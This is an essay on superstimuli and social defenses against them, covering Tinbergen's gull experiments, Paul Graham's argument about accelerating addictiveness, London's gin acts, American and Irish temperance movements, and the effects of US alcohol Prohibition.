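# How societies defend themselves against superstimuli: temperance, tobacco control, sugar taxes and the speed of AI

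## What is a superstimulus, and how can a society defend itself against one?

A superstimulus, or supernormal stimulus, is a product or signal that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural things the response evolved for. Researchers in animal behavior coined the term in the 1940s, and psychologists have since extended it to things people make, such as candy and pornography. Societies have usually defended themselves against such products. A defense is any norm, movement, tax, law, lawsuit or treatment by which a society reduces the harm a superstimulus does. Most of the evidence on how well defenses work, and how many years they take, comes from drinking, smoking and eating. The speed of a defense matters more as products change faster, especially if AI systems come to redesign them continuously.

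### From gull chicks to people

A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent regurgitates food. Around 1950 the Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck held a series of model heads in front of chicks, each slightly altered, and counted the pecks. The chicks pecked most at a model that hardly resembled a gull, a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip.

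Tinbergen and Perdeck ran no statistical test, but Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison with 31 incubator-hatched chicks of a related species. The chicks, about a day old on average, pecked the rod 21.7 times per 30 seconds and a card model of an adult's head 17.1 times. Ross-Smith then tested the rod's features separately. Adding white stripes to an ordinary model head raised the count by 6.7 pecks, red coloring by 3.6, extra length by 0.6 and thinness by 0.1. These gains total 11.0, close to the whole rod's lead of 10.5 over the plain head in the same series. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* states the general rule that an object combining several such triggers, each adding to the effect, can draw a stronger response than almost anything in nature.

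The effect has limits. Chicks pecked most at rods 3 to 4.5 millimeters thick and lost interest as the rods got thicker, so a designer has to find the most effective thickness by trial. Context also matters. In one later series, most of the models had at least three of the rod's features, and chicks pecked at the plain head almost as often as at the rod, perhaps because seeing so many attractive models made them peck more in general. Textbook accounts of Tinbergen's work are also simpler than his data. *Tinbergen revisited* notes that a separate test is famous for showing that chicks prefer a red patch on the bill, but the chicks in the original experiment pecked more at a black one.

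Ross-Smith discusses one possible explanation for why animals are vulnerable to superstimuli: natural selection tunes a response only over the range of things a species meets. Gulls' ancestors never met a striped rod, so selection never worked against chicks that preferred one. The human taste for sweetness has the same limitation. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* describes this taste as an if-then rule: if food tastes sweet, eat it now. The rule served people well when sweetness meant ripe fruit and fruit was scarce. It makes no exception for shops that sell sugar all day, and adaptations take thousands of generations to adjust.

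In *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), Deirdre Barrett, an evolutionary psychologist at Harvard Medical School, applied Tinbergen's idea to people. She observed that people make their own superstimuli, whereas animals mostly encounter ones made by experimenters. Her category is very broad, with examples ranging from candy and stuffed animals to pornography and atomic bombs, and she accepts that some are harmless.

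The concept applies less precisely to people than to animals. In a gull experiment, researchers can count pecks and use the parent's bill as a natural benchmark, but it is hard to say what in nature a cigarette exaggerates. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* acknowledges that researchers still dispute what separates a superstimulus from an ordinary stimulus, and whether making or seeking superstimuli is harmful at all. For drugs and processed food, it is more useful to compare a product with a milder predecessor. In *I Am a Fake Loop*, Hendlin (2018) gives the example of flue-curing, a way of drying tobacco that makes the smoke softer on the throat. Older tobacco caused throat irritation and dizziness, which smokers could take as signs that they should stop, and flue-curing removed much of that warning. His example from food is orange juice without the fiber of the orange.

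*Edible evolution* describes a 2019 feeding trial by Hall and colleagues in which people could eat as much as they liked. On an ultra-processed diet, they gained weight and ate about 500 more kilocalories a day than on a minimally processed one. The researchers had matched the two diets for macronutrients and palatability, so the overeating is hard to explain by irresistible taste alone. The result fits better with Hendlin's point about missing brakes.

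### Why willpower is a weak answer

Barrett's remedy begins with self-control. She hopes that the picture of a songbird leaving its eggs to sit on a giant plaster one will help people notice when they are doing something similar. In the Harvard Gazette's *Getting to obesity's bottom line* (2007), she defends willpower in dieting, saying that choosing food takes effort at first but then becomes routine, like a daily drive to work.

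VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues report in *Adult Smoking Cessation* that in 2022, 67.7% of American adults who smoked wanted to quit and 53.3% tried within the year, but only 8.8% succeeded. Most of those who tried used neither counseling nor medication. Smokers with a graduate degree were about a third more likely to try than smokers who had not finished high school (64.9% against 47.7%), but about four times as likely to succeed (16.8% against 4.0%). Success therefore depended a good deal on people's circumstances, not only on whether they tried.

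Most smokers can quit eventually even if few succeed in any one year. By 2021, 66.5% of US adults who had ever smoked had quit, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. If 8.8% of the remaining smokers in a group quit each year and none relapsed, half the group would have quit in seven or eight years. But the 66.5% somewhat overstates what willpower alone can do, because surveys miss smokers who have died, and people quit over decades in which governments taxed cigarettes and drove smoking out of offices and restaurants.

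Willpower is unreliable because people need it so often. Someone who meets a temptation 20 times a day and resists 99% of the time has an 82% chance of getting through a day without a lapse, a 24% chance of getting through a week, and about a 0.25% chance of getting through a month. This calculation treats each temptation as independent. Barrett would object that habits make later refusals easier, and she would be right about some people, but even a habit is easier to keep when the temptation appears twice a day instead of 20 times.

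Decades of public health advice did not keep foods engineered for reward and convenience from spreading. Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt (2026) point out in *Beyond False Dichotomies in Ultra-Processed Food Policy* that companies filled the shops with these products while campaigns were telling people to eat better. This overlap in time cannot show how people would have eaten without the advice.

Hendlin goes further and argues that talk of weak-willed consumers mainly serves producers, who can then deny responsibility for the effects of their products and advertisements. Barrett's practical case for regulation does not depend on that claim. She recommends regulation as well as self-control, particularly where public health is at stake. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts*, her reason is that people live inside the artificial environment and have nowhere to escape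 to, whereas a laboratory animal that escapes returns to natural stimuli.

### The kinds of defense

Norms are shared expectations about how people should behave, upheld by approval and disapproval. They change what the people around a user think of the habit. They can also make it inconvenient without a tax, as when a smoker has to leave the table and stand in the rain. Norms apply even in homes, where inspectors do not go. Their weakness is that no one can bring a norm into force on a given date, although movements try. Temperance, organized persuasion to drink less or not at all, was one such attempt. It differs from prohibition, which is a legal ban.

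Taxes reduce purchases by raising prices. Their effect depends on pass-through, which is the share of the tax that reaches the shelf price, and price elasticity, which is the percentage change in purchases for each 1% rise in price. Suppose a government puts a $1 tax on a $5 product, with pass-through of 80% and an elasticity of −0.5. The shelf price rises by 80 cents, or 16%, and purchases fall by about 8%. If the seller absorbs half the tax instead, the price rises by 10% and purchases fall by about 5%. A tax can therefore have little effect because buyers hardly respond or because the price hardly rises, and a government cannot tell which from sales figures alone.

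Product rules change the product itself, for instance by capping an ingredient or banning a flavor, so they can help people who never decide to cut down. Producers respond by reformulating, which means changing the ingredients or design. The change may be what regulators wanted, or it may be cosmetic. The Global Health Advocacy Incubator's *From Tobacco to Ultra Processed Food* (2026) accuses both tobacco and food companies of "health washing", by which it means altering a product so that it looks safer while keeping what makes it addictive.

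Age limits and bans restrict access. An age limit is meant to prevent the habit from starting in youth and still lets adults buy the product, while a ban removes legal supply for everyone. Both encourage substitution, in which users or producers move from a restricted product to an unrestricted one, and a ban may also create an illegal market. Whether either reduces total harm depends on what people use instead.

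Lawsuits raise the producer's costs. A company that expects to pay for the illness its product causes has a reason to change the product or its marketing, though it may just charge more, in which case the lawsuit works like a court-imposed tax. Treatments act on the user's appetite through medication or counseling. They suit people who haven't been deterred by disapproval and high prices, but they reach only one patient at a time, and new users can replace those who stop.

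In practice, these measures arrive together. A country that taxes cigarettes usually also restricts their sale, while public opinion of smoking is changing too. To credit any one measure with a fall in use, a researcher needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without that measure. A drop in prevalence, the share of a population that uses a product at a given time, does not by itself show which measure caused it.

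### Graham's argument about speed

All of these defenses take time, and in *The Acceleration of Addictiveness*, the programmer and startup investor Paul Graham (2010) argued that time was running short. He begins with hard liquor, cigarettes, heroin and crack, each a concentrated form of something less addictive. He argues that they were concentrated by ordinary technological progress, which makes things do more of what people want. The same process cures diseases and turns opium into heroin. A society cannot easily stop the harmful progress while keeping the beneficial progress, and Graham thinks bans often do more harm than good.

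Graham argues that because technological progress is accelerating, more and more of the things people like will become things they like too much. His examples in 2010 were processed food, online games and Facebook.

Societies respond to superstimuli by developing protective customs, which Graham calls "antibodies". He gives the example of smoking: when he was a child, his parents kept ashtrays for guests although neither of them smoked, but by 2010 smokers huddled outside office doors. He grants that legislation contributed a lot to this change but argues that the laws could not have passed if customs had not already changed. The process took on the order of 100 years. Unless customs can start to form faster, people will encounter each new addiction before there are customs to protect them, and will have to work out for themselves what to avoid. Even suspicion of everything new would not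 be enough, because familiar things can become addictive too. Graham says he got hooked on the internet because it became addictive while he was already using it.

The essay contains no data, but its argument implies a simple calculation. If a custom takes a fixed time to form after a product of this kind appears, the number of products in use without a custom is that time divided by the interval between new products. With a lag of 100 years and a new product every 25 years, there are four such products at any time, and with a new product every five years there are twenty. This assumes that the lag stays constant and that every product needs its own custom. I am inclined to doubt the second assumption, because a family that keeps phones out of the bedroom does not have to start again with each new app.

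Three of the essay's claims can be checked against history, and each could be false even if the others are true. One is that societies develop defenses at all. Supporting it requires evidence of a lasting fall in use or harm that is larger than would have happened without the defenses. Graham offers one case of this.

His claim that customs come before laws can be tested by checking whether opinion had turned against a product, and its use had begun to fall, before a law passed. If these changes came only afterward, the law may have created the custom. Both can happen with the same product, as when people change their minds about smoking indoors, support a ban, and after a few years of the ban find indoor smoke intolerable. The order matters in practice because a government that can change customs by law does not have to wait for them to change first.

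The claim that the lag is too long depends on when we start counting. Response lag is the time from a product's mass adoption to a lasting fall in its use or harm. Graham's 100 years appear to run from the cigarette's first spread, and so include the decades before most people knew that smoking was dangerous. He says smoking went from normal to seedy in about 20 years. If ignorance caused most of the delay, societies could respond much faster to a product whose harm shows early.

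The antibody metaphor also implies that societies recover. Immune systems evolved to clear infections, but nothing comparable guarantees that a society will turn against a profitable product whose makers spend money to keep it respectable. People may keep using the product indefinitely, or they may switch to a substitute, so that sales of the original fall but the harm continues. Anyone who claims a recovery has to show it in each case and say how complete it is. Cigarettes are the success story in Graham's essay, yet VanFrank and colleagues report that 11.6% of American adults, about 28.8 million people, still smoked them in 2022.

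## Did the temperance movements reduce drinking?

Hard liquor comes first on Graham's list of concentrated pleasures, and people organized against it long before they organized against cigarettes. Temperance movements asked drinkers to stop voluntarily, so their record is a good test of what norms can do with little help from the law. In the United States, drinking fell steeply after 1830 and has never returned to its old level, and the movement probably deserves a good share of the credit. In Ireland, legal spirits sales halved during a faster campaign, but drinking later rose again. In London's earlier struggle with gin, by contrast, reformers relied mainly on legislation.

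### London's gin laws

Gin spread in England from the 1690s, partly because the government had cut duties to help distillers who used English grain. The historian Borsay reports in *Binge drinking and moral panics* that English distillers paid duty on just over half a million gallons of spirits in 1690. By the 1720s London alone produced about 2.5 million gallons of gin a year, and output peaked at 7 to 8 million gallons in the 1740s.

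The Gin Act of 1736 came close to a ban. Sellers had to buy a £50 license every year, and the Act prohibited sales of less than two gallons, so people who bought gin by the glass could no longer do so legally. According to *The ‘Mother Gin’ Controversy in the Early Eighteenth Century* (1988), Parliament rushed the Act through in a few weeks, and Londoners protested so fiercely that the government abandoned it and later repealed it. McGill University describes a black market, riots and prisons full of offenders. The authorities could not collect the fees from the many small, hidden gin shops.

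Parliament tried again in 1751, raising the tax on gin, doubling license fees, restricting the number of outlets and threatening illegal sellers with prison. Some accounts describe the 1751 fees as a cut, probably because they compare them with the £50 fee of 1736. The important difference was that the new law left room for a legal retail trade, whereas in 1736 almost every seller was outside the law from the first day. A publican with an affordable license has something to lose by breaking the rules.

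Gin production fell 39%, from 7 million gallons in 1751 to 4.25 million in 1752, and by the late 1750s it was between 2 and 3 million. History Today's *End of the Gin Craze* gives the conventional view that the 1751 Gin Act succeeded where earlier laws had failed. But Loxton's *What Was the Gin Craze?*, the source of the 1751 and 1752 figures, attributes the decline to the rising cost of grain. Distillers made gin from grain, so a poor harvest raised their costs. It also raised the price of bread, which left the poor with less to spend on drink. Wages were also falling, and Methodist preachers were active in the same years.

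A drop straight after a new law fits either explanation, so it helps to look at more than one law. In *Can legislation prevent debauchery?*, Warner, Her and colleagues (2001) analyzed spirits consumption from 1700 to 1771 together with taxes and real wages. They found that each of the three major gin acts reduced consumption only briefly, even the 1751 Act, which in their view succeeded "by accident rather than by design". They also concluded that drinking declined only after large numbers of people had experienced the damage gin did. If so, no act of Parliament could have made the decline happen much sooner.

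Borsay cautions that total alcohol consumption may also have fallen less than gin output. The campaigners did not oppose beer. William Hogarth published *Gin Lane*, his print of squalor, with a companion, *Beer Street*, in which the drinkers are prosperous and healthy.

### The American decline after 1830

Americans drank heavily before they had an organized temperance movement. In 1770 they drank about three and a half gallons of pure alcohol per person a year, mostly as rum and cider, according to Rorabaugh's *Alcohol in America* (1991). People drank with every meal, and toddlers finished the sugary dregs of their parents' rum. By the late 1820s the figure was almost four gallons. The often-quoted estimate of seven gallons in 1830 is for adults only, and the two numbers agree if adults were a little under 60% of the population and did nearly all the drinking.

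Most of this alcohol came from spirits. The University of Central Florida's *Strategies of Sobriety* cites an estimate of more than five gallons of spirits per person in 1830, typically at 45% alcohol, which is at least 2.25 gallons of pure alcohol. Rum and whiskey were cheap and easy to find, and the number of American distilleries had risen from 2,579 in 1792 to 14,191 in 1810.

Advice alone had not stopped the rise in drinking. Benjamin Rush, a prominent physician, published a pamphlet on the effects of spirits in 1784, but Americans went on drinking heavily for more than 40 years. The advice gained an organization behind it in 1826, when Protestant reformers in Boston founded the American Temperance Society, which sent out lecturers and encouraged towns to form their own societies. Members signed a pledge, at first usually to give up spirits and later, in many societies, to give up all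 alcohol.

A man who signed a temperance pledge had to rely on willpower less often because the people around him also discouraged drinking. His neighbors knew about the pledge, so he would lose their respect as well as his own if he broke it. The local society offered him meetings and company without alcohol, which mattered because most sociable occasions had involved drink. Churches treated drunkenness as a sin and sobriety as a sign of conversion. Some employers stopped handing out spirits during the working day and preferred to hire men who abstained, so a reputation for sobriety could be worth money. Refusing a glass also became less awkward as more people refused.

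By most accounts, the temperance movements greatly reduced drinking. American Heritage's *The Alcoholic Republic* (2025), a review of Rorabaugh's book, reports his conclusion that by the end of the 1830s temperance had turned Americans into "the world's most zealous abstainers". That phrase must exaggerate how far many people abstained, but the decline lasted. Americans have never again drunk as much as they did in 1830, and in the late twentieth century they drank less than half as much per head.

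### Was the movement the cause?

The timing rules out statewide bans as the cause of the decline. Reason's *Our Soggy Founders* points out that drinking fell dramatically before Maine became the first state to ban alcohol in 1851. Reason is a libertarian magazine with a stake in this argument, and its claim that the decline involved no legal coercion goes slightly too far, since Massachusetts briefly restricted retail sales of spirits in the late 1830s. Still, most of the decline came before the statewide bans, as Graham's account of customs and laws would predict.

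It is harder to separate the movement's effect from that of other changes in the same decades. Higher prices are one possible explanation for the decline, because cheap spirits had helped to drive consumption up, but the increase would have had to be very large. With a price elasticity of −0.5, for example, the price would have to double, and stay there, to halve purchases. A temporary rise in the cost of grain, of the kind that may have ended London's gin craze, could not explain a decline that lasted generations.

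Factory work may also help explain the decline in drinking. A man who tends a machine by the clock cannot drink through the day as a farmhand can, and Borsay suggests that industrialization helped make the case against heavy drinking credible in Britain. In the United States, however, Petroff (2023) notes in *Mobilizing the Home Front* that a self-employed person, often a farmer, still headed most households around the time of the Civil War. Factories therefore cannot explain most of a decline that was well under way in the 1830s, though factory owners may have influenced opinion out of proportion to their numbers.

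Safer water, coffee and tea made abstinence easier, and Borsay cites clean water as one reason the Victorian critique of alcohol could gain support. These alternatives probably worked together with temperance, since people who could give up alcohol still needed a reason to do so.

Religious revival is the hardest rival explanation to assess because it overlapped so closely with the temperance movement. The same ministers often preached both conversion and abstinence, sometimes to the same audience. We cannot tell from national figures whether a convert stopped drinking because of his new faith or because of the pledge he signed a month later. To find out, a researcher would have to compare towns that had both a revival and a temperance society with otherwise similar towns that had only a revival.

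Even perfect annual figures would not prove that temperance societies reduced drinking. People may have joined because they had already begun to drink less, or because they had seen whiskey harm their neighbors. Warner and colleagues describe London's gin consumption as rising and then falling, as in later drug scares, with the fall beginning once the damage was widespread. American drinking could have followed a similar course with a weaker movement, though probably more slowly.

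### Father Mathew's pledge in Ireland

Ireland is a sharper test because the change there was quick. In 1838 Theobald Mathew, a Capuchin friar in Cork, became president of a total abstinence society. His pledge, reproduced in O'Connor's *Alcohol in the DIB* (2020), required people to avoid all alcohol except as medicine or sacrament, and to discourage drunkenness in others. By 1844 the society claimed more than four million members, about half the population. Bretherton, in *The Battle between Carnival and Lent*, puts enrollment at over six million, roughly 75% of the Irish, but adds that some people pledged more than once.

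Legal spirits consumption fell 48% between 1838 and 1844, from 12.3 million gallons to 6.45 million, according to the historian John F. Quinn, quoted in McNally's *An Irishman's Diary*. Over the same period the number of whiskey retailers fell from 20,399 to 12,646. Library Ireland's *Father Theobald Mathew* gives almost identical volumes for 1839 and 1842, so most of the decline may have taken only three years, too short a time for factories, water supplies or drinking tastes to change that much on their own.

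A higher tax could explain the fall in sales on its own only if the price elasticity of demand was stronger than −3. Library Ireland also gives the duty collected in each year, and dividing it by the gallons sold gives 2 shillings and 4 pence a gallon in 1839 and 2 shillings and 8 pence in 1842, a rise of 14%. Duty was only part of the price, so this increase should have raised the shelf price by less than 14%, while sales fell by 47%.

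Some buyers did switch to illegal whiskey, at least later on. The government raised the duty on spirits again in 1842. In March 1843, according to the parliamentary record Hansard, Lord Monteagle told the House of Lords that the number of people in prison for distilling offenses had risen from 53 in January 1842 to 225 a year later. He argued that the duty, not temperance, had reduced the revenue from spirits. He wanted a lower duty, and the rise may partly reflect more police searches, but he was right that legal sales are an incomplete measure of drinking. Ireland already had an estimated 10,000 unlicensed stills in 1825. Some drinkers probably moved to beer as well, and McNally considers Guinness the main beneficiary of the shift away from spirits.

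Police replies to a questionnaire describe the campaign's effects more directly. The Irish administration sent it to every police district in 1840, and Bretherton studied the 101 replies that survive. Most officers who answered the question on conduct said that people behaved better after taking the pledge. But 38 of 48 officers also confirmed without qualification that many people were drunk when they took it or got drunk after deciding to take it. Many people believed Father Mathew had miraculous powers, and some pledgers hoped for a cure and came back to pledge again when the first attempt failed. Others had reason to fear their neighbors. In 1839 about 500 men returned to New Ross from a pledge meeting and resolved to have whips made to drive out anyone who broke his promise.

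Such enthusiasm was hard to keep up. O'Connor attributes the backsliding partly to poor organization and partly to a lack of alternatives to pastimes that involved drink, though reading rooms and marching bands provided some. People had often walked for days to take the pledge from Father Mathew himself, whom they trusted more than their local clergy, but by 1843 he could no longer revisit the places where he had begun. Many of his followers were also turning to Daniel O'Connell's campaign for an Irish parliament.

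The Great Famine then hit hardest in the counties where temperance had been strongest, and alcohol consumption grew even as the population declined. Nobody can say how many pledges would have lasted without the famine. But the movement was already losing momentum by the mid-1840s, and after Father Mathew's death in 1856 it languished until a more tightly organized Catholic association took up the cause in 1898. The results of American temperance lasted longer, perhaps mainly because its local societies could support members year after year.

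### The Women's Crusade of 1873–74

Despite efforts to persuade people not to drink, the number of registered liquor dealers in the United States grew from 80,000 in 1864 to 200,000 in 1873, far faster than the population. In December 1873, women in Fredonia, New York, began a protest against the dealers, and within months women were holding similar protests in 29 states. They met in churches, petitioned saloon owners, and then marched to the saloons to pray, sing and sit in, sometimes for days. Almost 150,000 women took part, at a time when women could vote only in Wyoming and Utah.

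García-Jimeno, Iglesias and Yildirim (2022), in *Information Networks and Collective Action*, studied how the protests spread through 802 of the country's 15,971 towns. Neighboring towns might both have protested because they had the same grievances, so the researchers used railroad accidents to test whether news from one town led another to protest. They recorded 471 accidents during the crusade and assumed that each one cut the rail links within 50 kilometers for seven days. Accidents have nothing to do with temperance, so if a town became less likely to protest when an accident cut it off from protesting neighbors, the likely reason is that it missed the news. The researchers compared each town with itself across five-day periods during the months when the protests grew fastest.

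In an average five-day period, a town had about a 0.3% chance of holding any crusade event. A protest in one neighboring town on the railroad multiplied that chance by 5.6 in the next period. News by telegraph had an even larger estimated effect. The two networks also strengthened each other. After a neighbor's protest, towns with both a rail link and a telegraph were 10 percentage points more likely to hold their own event within two weeks than towns with only one. Trains carried newspapers and traveling speakers, telegrams alerted editors and organizers, and women read the reports aloud at meetings before deciding what to do.

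The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The accident-based estimate for railroads is about nine times the simple correlation between neighbors' protests. García-Jimeno and colleagues attribute the gap to towns rarely holding two protests in quick succession, which lowers the simple correlation. Their results changed little when they assumed that accidents cut links within 80 or 120 kilometers, or when they used shorter or longer periods. But their accident source does not record how long each line was blocked, so their figure of seven days is a guess.

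Telegraph news may also have discouraged some protests. In the main analysis, telegraph reports from one period earlier made a new protest more likely, while reports from two periods earlier made it slightly less likely. One possible reason is that women learned from later reports whether the saloons had closed. The negative effect disappeared when the researchers used three-day periods, so it may be a fluke.

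The saloons that closed generally reopened. García-Jimeno and colleagues describe the crusade's success in shutting saloons as short-lived, though they had no data on closures in each town. Petroff cites a survey by historian Jack Blocker that found little long-run effect on the supply of alcohol. Men may also have retaliated at the polls. In the 1874 elections, the Democrats, who opposed temperance, made large gains in Ohio, where the crusade was most active.

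The crusade's lasting result was the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which crusaders founded in 1874 and which later campaigned for votes for women and for national Prohibition. The crusade had drawn on earlier organizing. Petroff found that towns where women had run a volunteer society for soldiers during the Civil War were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to hold a protest. Unmeasured differences between towns might explain part of that gap, but the gap suggests that a movement can spread quickly when people already know how to run one.

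### Status or harm?

In *Symbolic Crusade* (1963), the sociologist Joseph Gusfield interpreted American temperance as a contest over status. Abstinence was part of how native-born, middle-class Protestants lived, and they defended it more fiercely as Catholic immigrants with different customs arrived in the cities. On this view, a victory over drink had value as a public sign of whose customs the country respected, even if nobody drank less. According to the encyclopedia entry *Temperance and Temperance Movement*, abstainers celebrated sobriety during a surge of Irish immigration as a quick way to tell who was respectable. The historian Barbara Epstein similarly interprets the Women's Crusade as a reaction by middle-class women to the growing influence of working-class immigrants.

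Blocker replies that the crusaders were mainly responding to the harm they suffered from their own male relatives' drinking. A husband who drank his wages could leave a family without food, and a wife had few legal or financial means of escape. Temperance campaigners spoke constantly of violence, lost earnings and neglect. Some states, including Ohio, let people sue alcohol dealers for the damage they suffered, so lawmakers also accepted that the harm was real.

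The geography of the crusade gives Blocker some support, since more than three quarters of the protests took place in the Midwest, where alcohol consumption was highest. García-Jimeno and colleagues also compared protesting towns with other towns, using census records that included birthplace. By the end of the crusade, the two groups differed significantly in region, religious mix, black population share and rail connections, but not in the other characteristics compared. That counts somewhat against the idea that immigrants' presence set off the protests, although women in a town with no immigrants could still resent immigrants elsewhere. In the first half of the crusade, however, the protesting towns had fewer alcohol sellers per person than other towns, which fits Blocker's account less well.

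Hostility to immigrants varied within the movement. Petroff notes that women's campaigners tried to recruit immigrant women, whereas the male-led Anti-Saloon League later sought allies among opponents of immigration. Father Mathew, an Irish Catholic priest, toured 25 American states from 1849, and over 600,000 people reportedly took his pledge. Concern about status and concern about harm can both have motivated the same person, and neither motive shows whether the campaigns reduced drinking. Gusfield's interpretation does help explain a practical weakness of the campaigns, because people have a reason to refuse abstinence when it becomes a mark of belonging to another group.

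### How far persuasion could go alone

Persuasion worked best on people who already belonged to a community that valued sobriety, or wanted to join one. A young clerk hoping for promotion, or a farmer whose church had turned against whiskey, had plenty of reasons to sign and keep a pledge. An immigrant laborer whose friends met in the saloon had far fewer, and he might have lost those friends if he gave up drink. Such a movement can greatly reduce average drinking without changing the habits of many heavy drinkers.

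Persuasion also required constant recruitment, because each new generation had to be won over while the liquor trade kept advertising and opening new shops. The decline in American drinking shows that this could succeed over a long period without a national ban, and it is the strongest evidence in the history of alcohol that norms can reduce drinking. Many reformers nevertheless came to believe that persuasion would never be enough. The Anti-Saloon League focused on changing the law, and *Prohibition's Greatest Myths* dates the end of the temperance movement and the start of the prohibition movement to the 1890s.

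## What did banning alcohol achieve, and what replaced the bans?

The reformers who had lost faith in persuasion won a national ban on alcohol in January 1920. American drinking probably fell by about 70% at first, but roughly half of that reduction had disappeared by the end of the decade, and the country repealed the ban in 1933. The Soviet Union severely restricted alcohol in 1985, and deaths fell quickly, but drinking returned to its old level within a decade. The defenses that lasted demand less of drinkers and include licenses, taxes, age limits and, more recently, legal minimum prices.

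### What the law banned

By the time national Prohibition began, almost 80% of US counties already had some form of prohibition, up from no more than 15% in 1900 (García-Jimeno 2011, *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*). But the dry counties were mostly rural, and just over half the population still lived in wet states in 1918. The state laws also allowed some alcohol. Alabama, for example, let any citizen import two quarts of spirits every fifteen days (Dills and Miron 2003, *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*). That comes to about 12 gallons a year, more than twice what the average American drank in 1830.

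The Eighteenth Amendment went much further. It banned the production, sale and transport of alcohol nationwide, and the Volstead Act, which put it into effect, covered any drink with more than 0.5% alcohol. Neither made drinking a crime. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) lists the other gaps: people could make some alcohol at home, and producers could sell it for medicinal and religious purposes. Brewers could make real beer if they then removed most of the alcohol, and factories could make industrial alcohol.

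Congress paid for only a small federal force because it expected states and cities to do most of the policing. Even so, García-Jimeno found that federal prosecutions for Prohibition offenses rose from just over 100 per million people in 1920 to almost 500 in 1925, when they made up 80% of federal criminal cases. Courts coped by holding "bargain days", when offenders pleaded guilty and paid a small fine.

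### How much did people drink?

Nobody recorded illegal sales, so researchers infer consumption from the harm drinking causes. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, by Miron and Zwiebel, uses statistics on mortality, mental health and crime, including deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism and arrests for drunkenness. Researchers can measure how these figures move with consumption in years with legal sales, then use that relationship to estimate consumption in years without sales records.

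Miron and Zwiebel concluded that drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level at the start of Prohibition, then rose to 60–70% of that level within several years. It hardly changed immediately after repeal in 1933 and took roughly another decade to return to its old level. This suggests that the ban was no longer preventing much drinking by the time it ended, since consumption should otherwise have jumped.

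Each of these indicators can mislead. Arrests depend on how strictly police enforce the law, and they fall if people drink at home instead of in a saloon. Cirrhosis usually takes years to develop. Poisonous bootleg liquor may have added to the deaths recorded under alcoholism. The indicators also reflect heavy drinking more than the habits of people who had a beer with dinner, which may have changed more.

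Most other estimates of drinking in the later years are similar. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that considers Prohibition a failure, cites the economist Clark Warburton's finding that purchases may have fallen only 20% between 1911–14 and 1927–30. Jacks and colleagues take a more favorable view of the ban. They note that recorded consumption in 1934, the first year after repeal, was 37% of its 1910 peak and did not pass that peak until the 1970s. The 1934 figure probably understates actual drinking, because some bootleggers kept selling after repeal.

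### Did the ban save lives?

Between 1920 and 1933, cirrhosis killed an average of 7.3 Americans per 100,000 each year, compared with 11.5 in the other years of the twentieth century up to 1997. But Dills and Miron showed that the death rate began to fall in 1908, fell faster from about 1916, and had almost reached its 1920 level by 1919, the year before the ban. Earlier writers had compared a year such as 1915 with one such as 1925 and credited Prohibition with cutting cirrhosis deaths by almost half, which counted the decline before the ban as an effect of it.

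Dills and Miron found that state bans had almost no effect on the early decline, although many states went dry in the 1910s. They compared states that adopted bans at different times, allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes. Some of the steepest declines came in New York, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, which had no state bans during that time. Federal wartime limits on distilling and brewing may have contributed to the decline, as may the fall in immigration and the 1918 influenza epidemic, which killed some people who would otherwise have died of cirrhosis.

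Dills and Miron estimated that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by 10–20%, after accounting for the earlier decline. The estimate is fragile, as their models gave results ranging from a 31% reduction to a 21% increase. It is still compatible with a large fall in drinking, because they calculate that a 1% change in alcohol consumption changes cirrhosis deaths by 0.4–0.7%. A 10–20% fall in deaths would therefore imply a 14–43% fall in drinking, a range that includes Miron and Zwiebel's estimate for the later years.

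*Did Early Twentieth-Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?* (Law and Marks, 2020) found, by contrast, that state bans introduced between 1900 and 1920 significantly reduced mortality. It counted deaths from alcohol-related disease and from poor decisions, not only from cirrhosis. It also dated each ban from when enforcement began and allowed for counties that were already dry, which is sensible because a state ban can't have much effect there. However, Jacks and colleagues found serious errors in the county records the study used. In the few states they checked closely, about three quarters of the entries were wrong. Those checks covered the 1880s and 1890s, so the later records may be better, but it remains uncertain whether the state bans reduced mortality.

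Repeal offers a cleaner test because it did not happen everywhere at once. By 1935, 2,120 counties allowed some alcohol sales and 991 did not. *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2017) compares nearby counties in groups of three: one that allowed alcohol sales (wet), one that stayed dry but had a wet neighbor, and one that stayed dry among dry neighbors. Relative to the third group, infant mortality rose by 4.0% in the wet counties and by 4.7% in the dry counties with wet neighbors. Applied to the whole country, these effects imply 26,960 additional infant deaths from 1934 to 1939.

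Drinking during pregnancy is the likely cause, since few people then knew it could harm the child. But Jacks and colleagues had no data on what mothers drank. Counties also chose whether to allow alcohol sales, and those that did may have differed from the others in ways that affected infants' health.

Repeal also prevented some deaths. Bootleggers had redistilled industrial alcohol for drinking, and in the mid-1920s the federal government ordered manufacturers to add large amounts of methanol, a poison that is very hard to remove. In their study of cities, Jacks and colleagues found that deaths from accidents other than car crashes fell by 11.6%, or about 3,277 a year, when a city legalized alcohol. They attribute the decline to safer alcohol, although the category also includes falls and drownings. The additional infant deaths come to about 4,500 a year, so on these estimates repeal probably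 caused more deaths than it prevented, at least in the short run.

Any lasting benefit to people born under the bans was small on average. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The longevity of dry laws* (2025) reports that children born in counties under statewide or federal prohibition lived about two months (0.17 years) longer in old age.

### Why the ban eroded

Smugglers supplied most of the illegal liquor at first, while domestic producers were still setting up. Illegal distilleries then caught up with demand, and small stills and home production spread too widely for the police to suppress. By most accounts, alcohol became several times more expensive. Dills and Miron are skeptical, because the usual comparisons don't adjust for a 75% rise in the general price level, and because the cheapest liquor sometimes cost less than before the war and buyers who found it could stock up.

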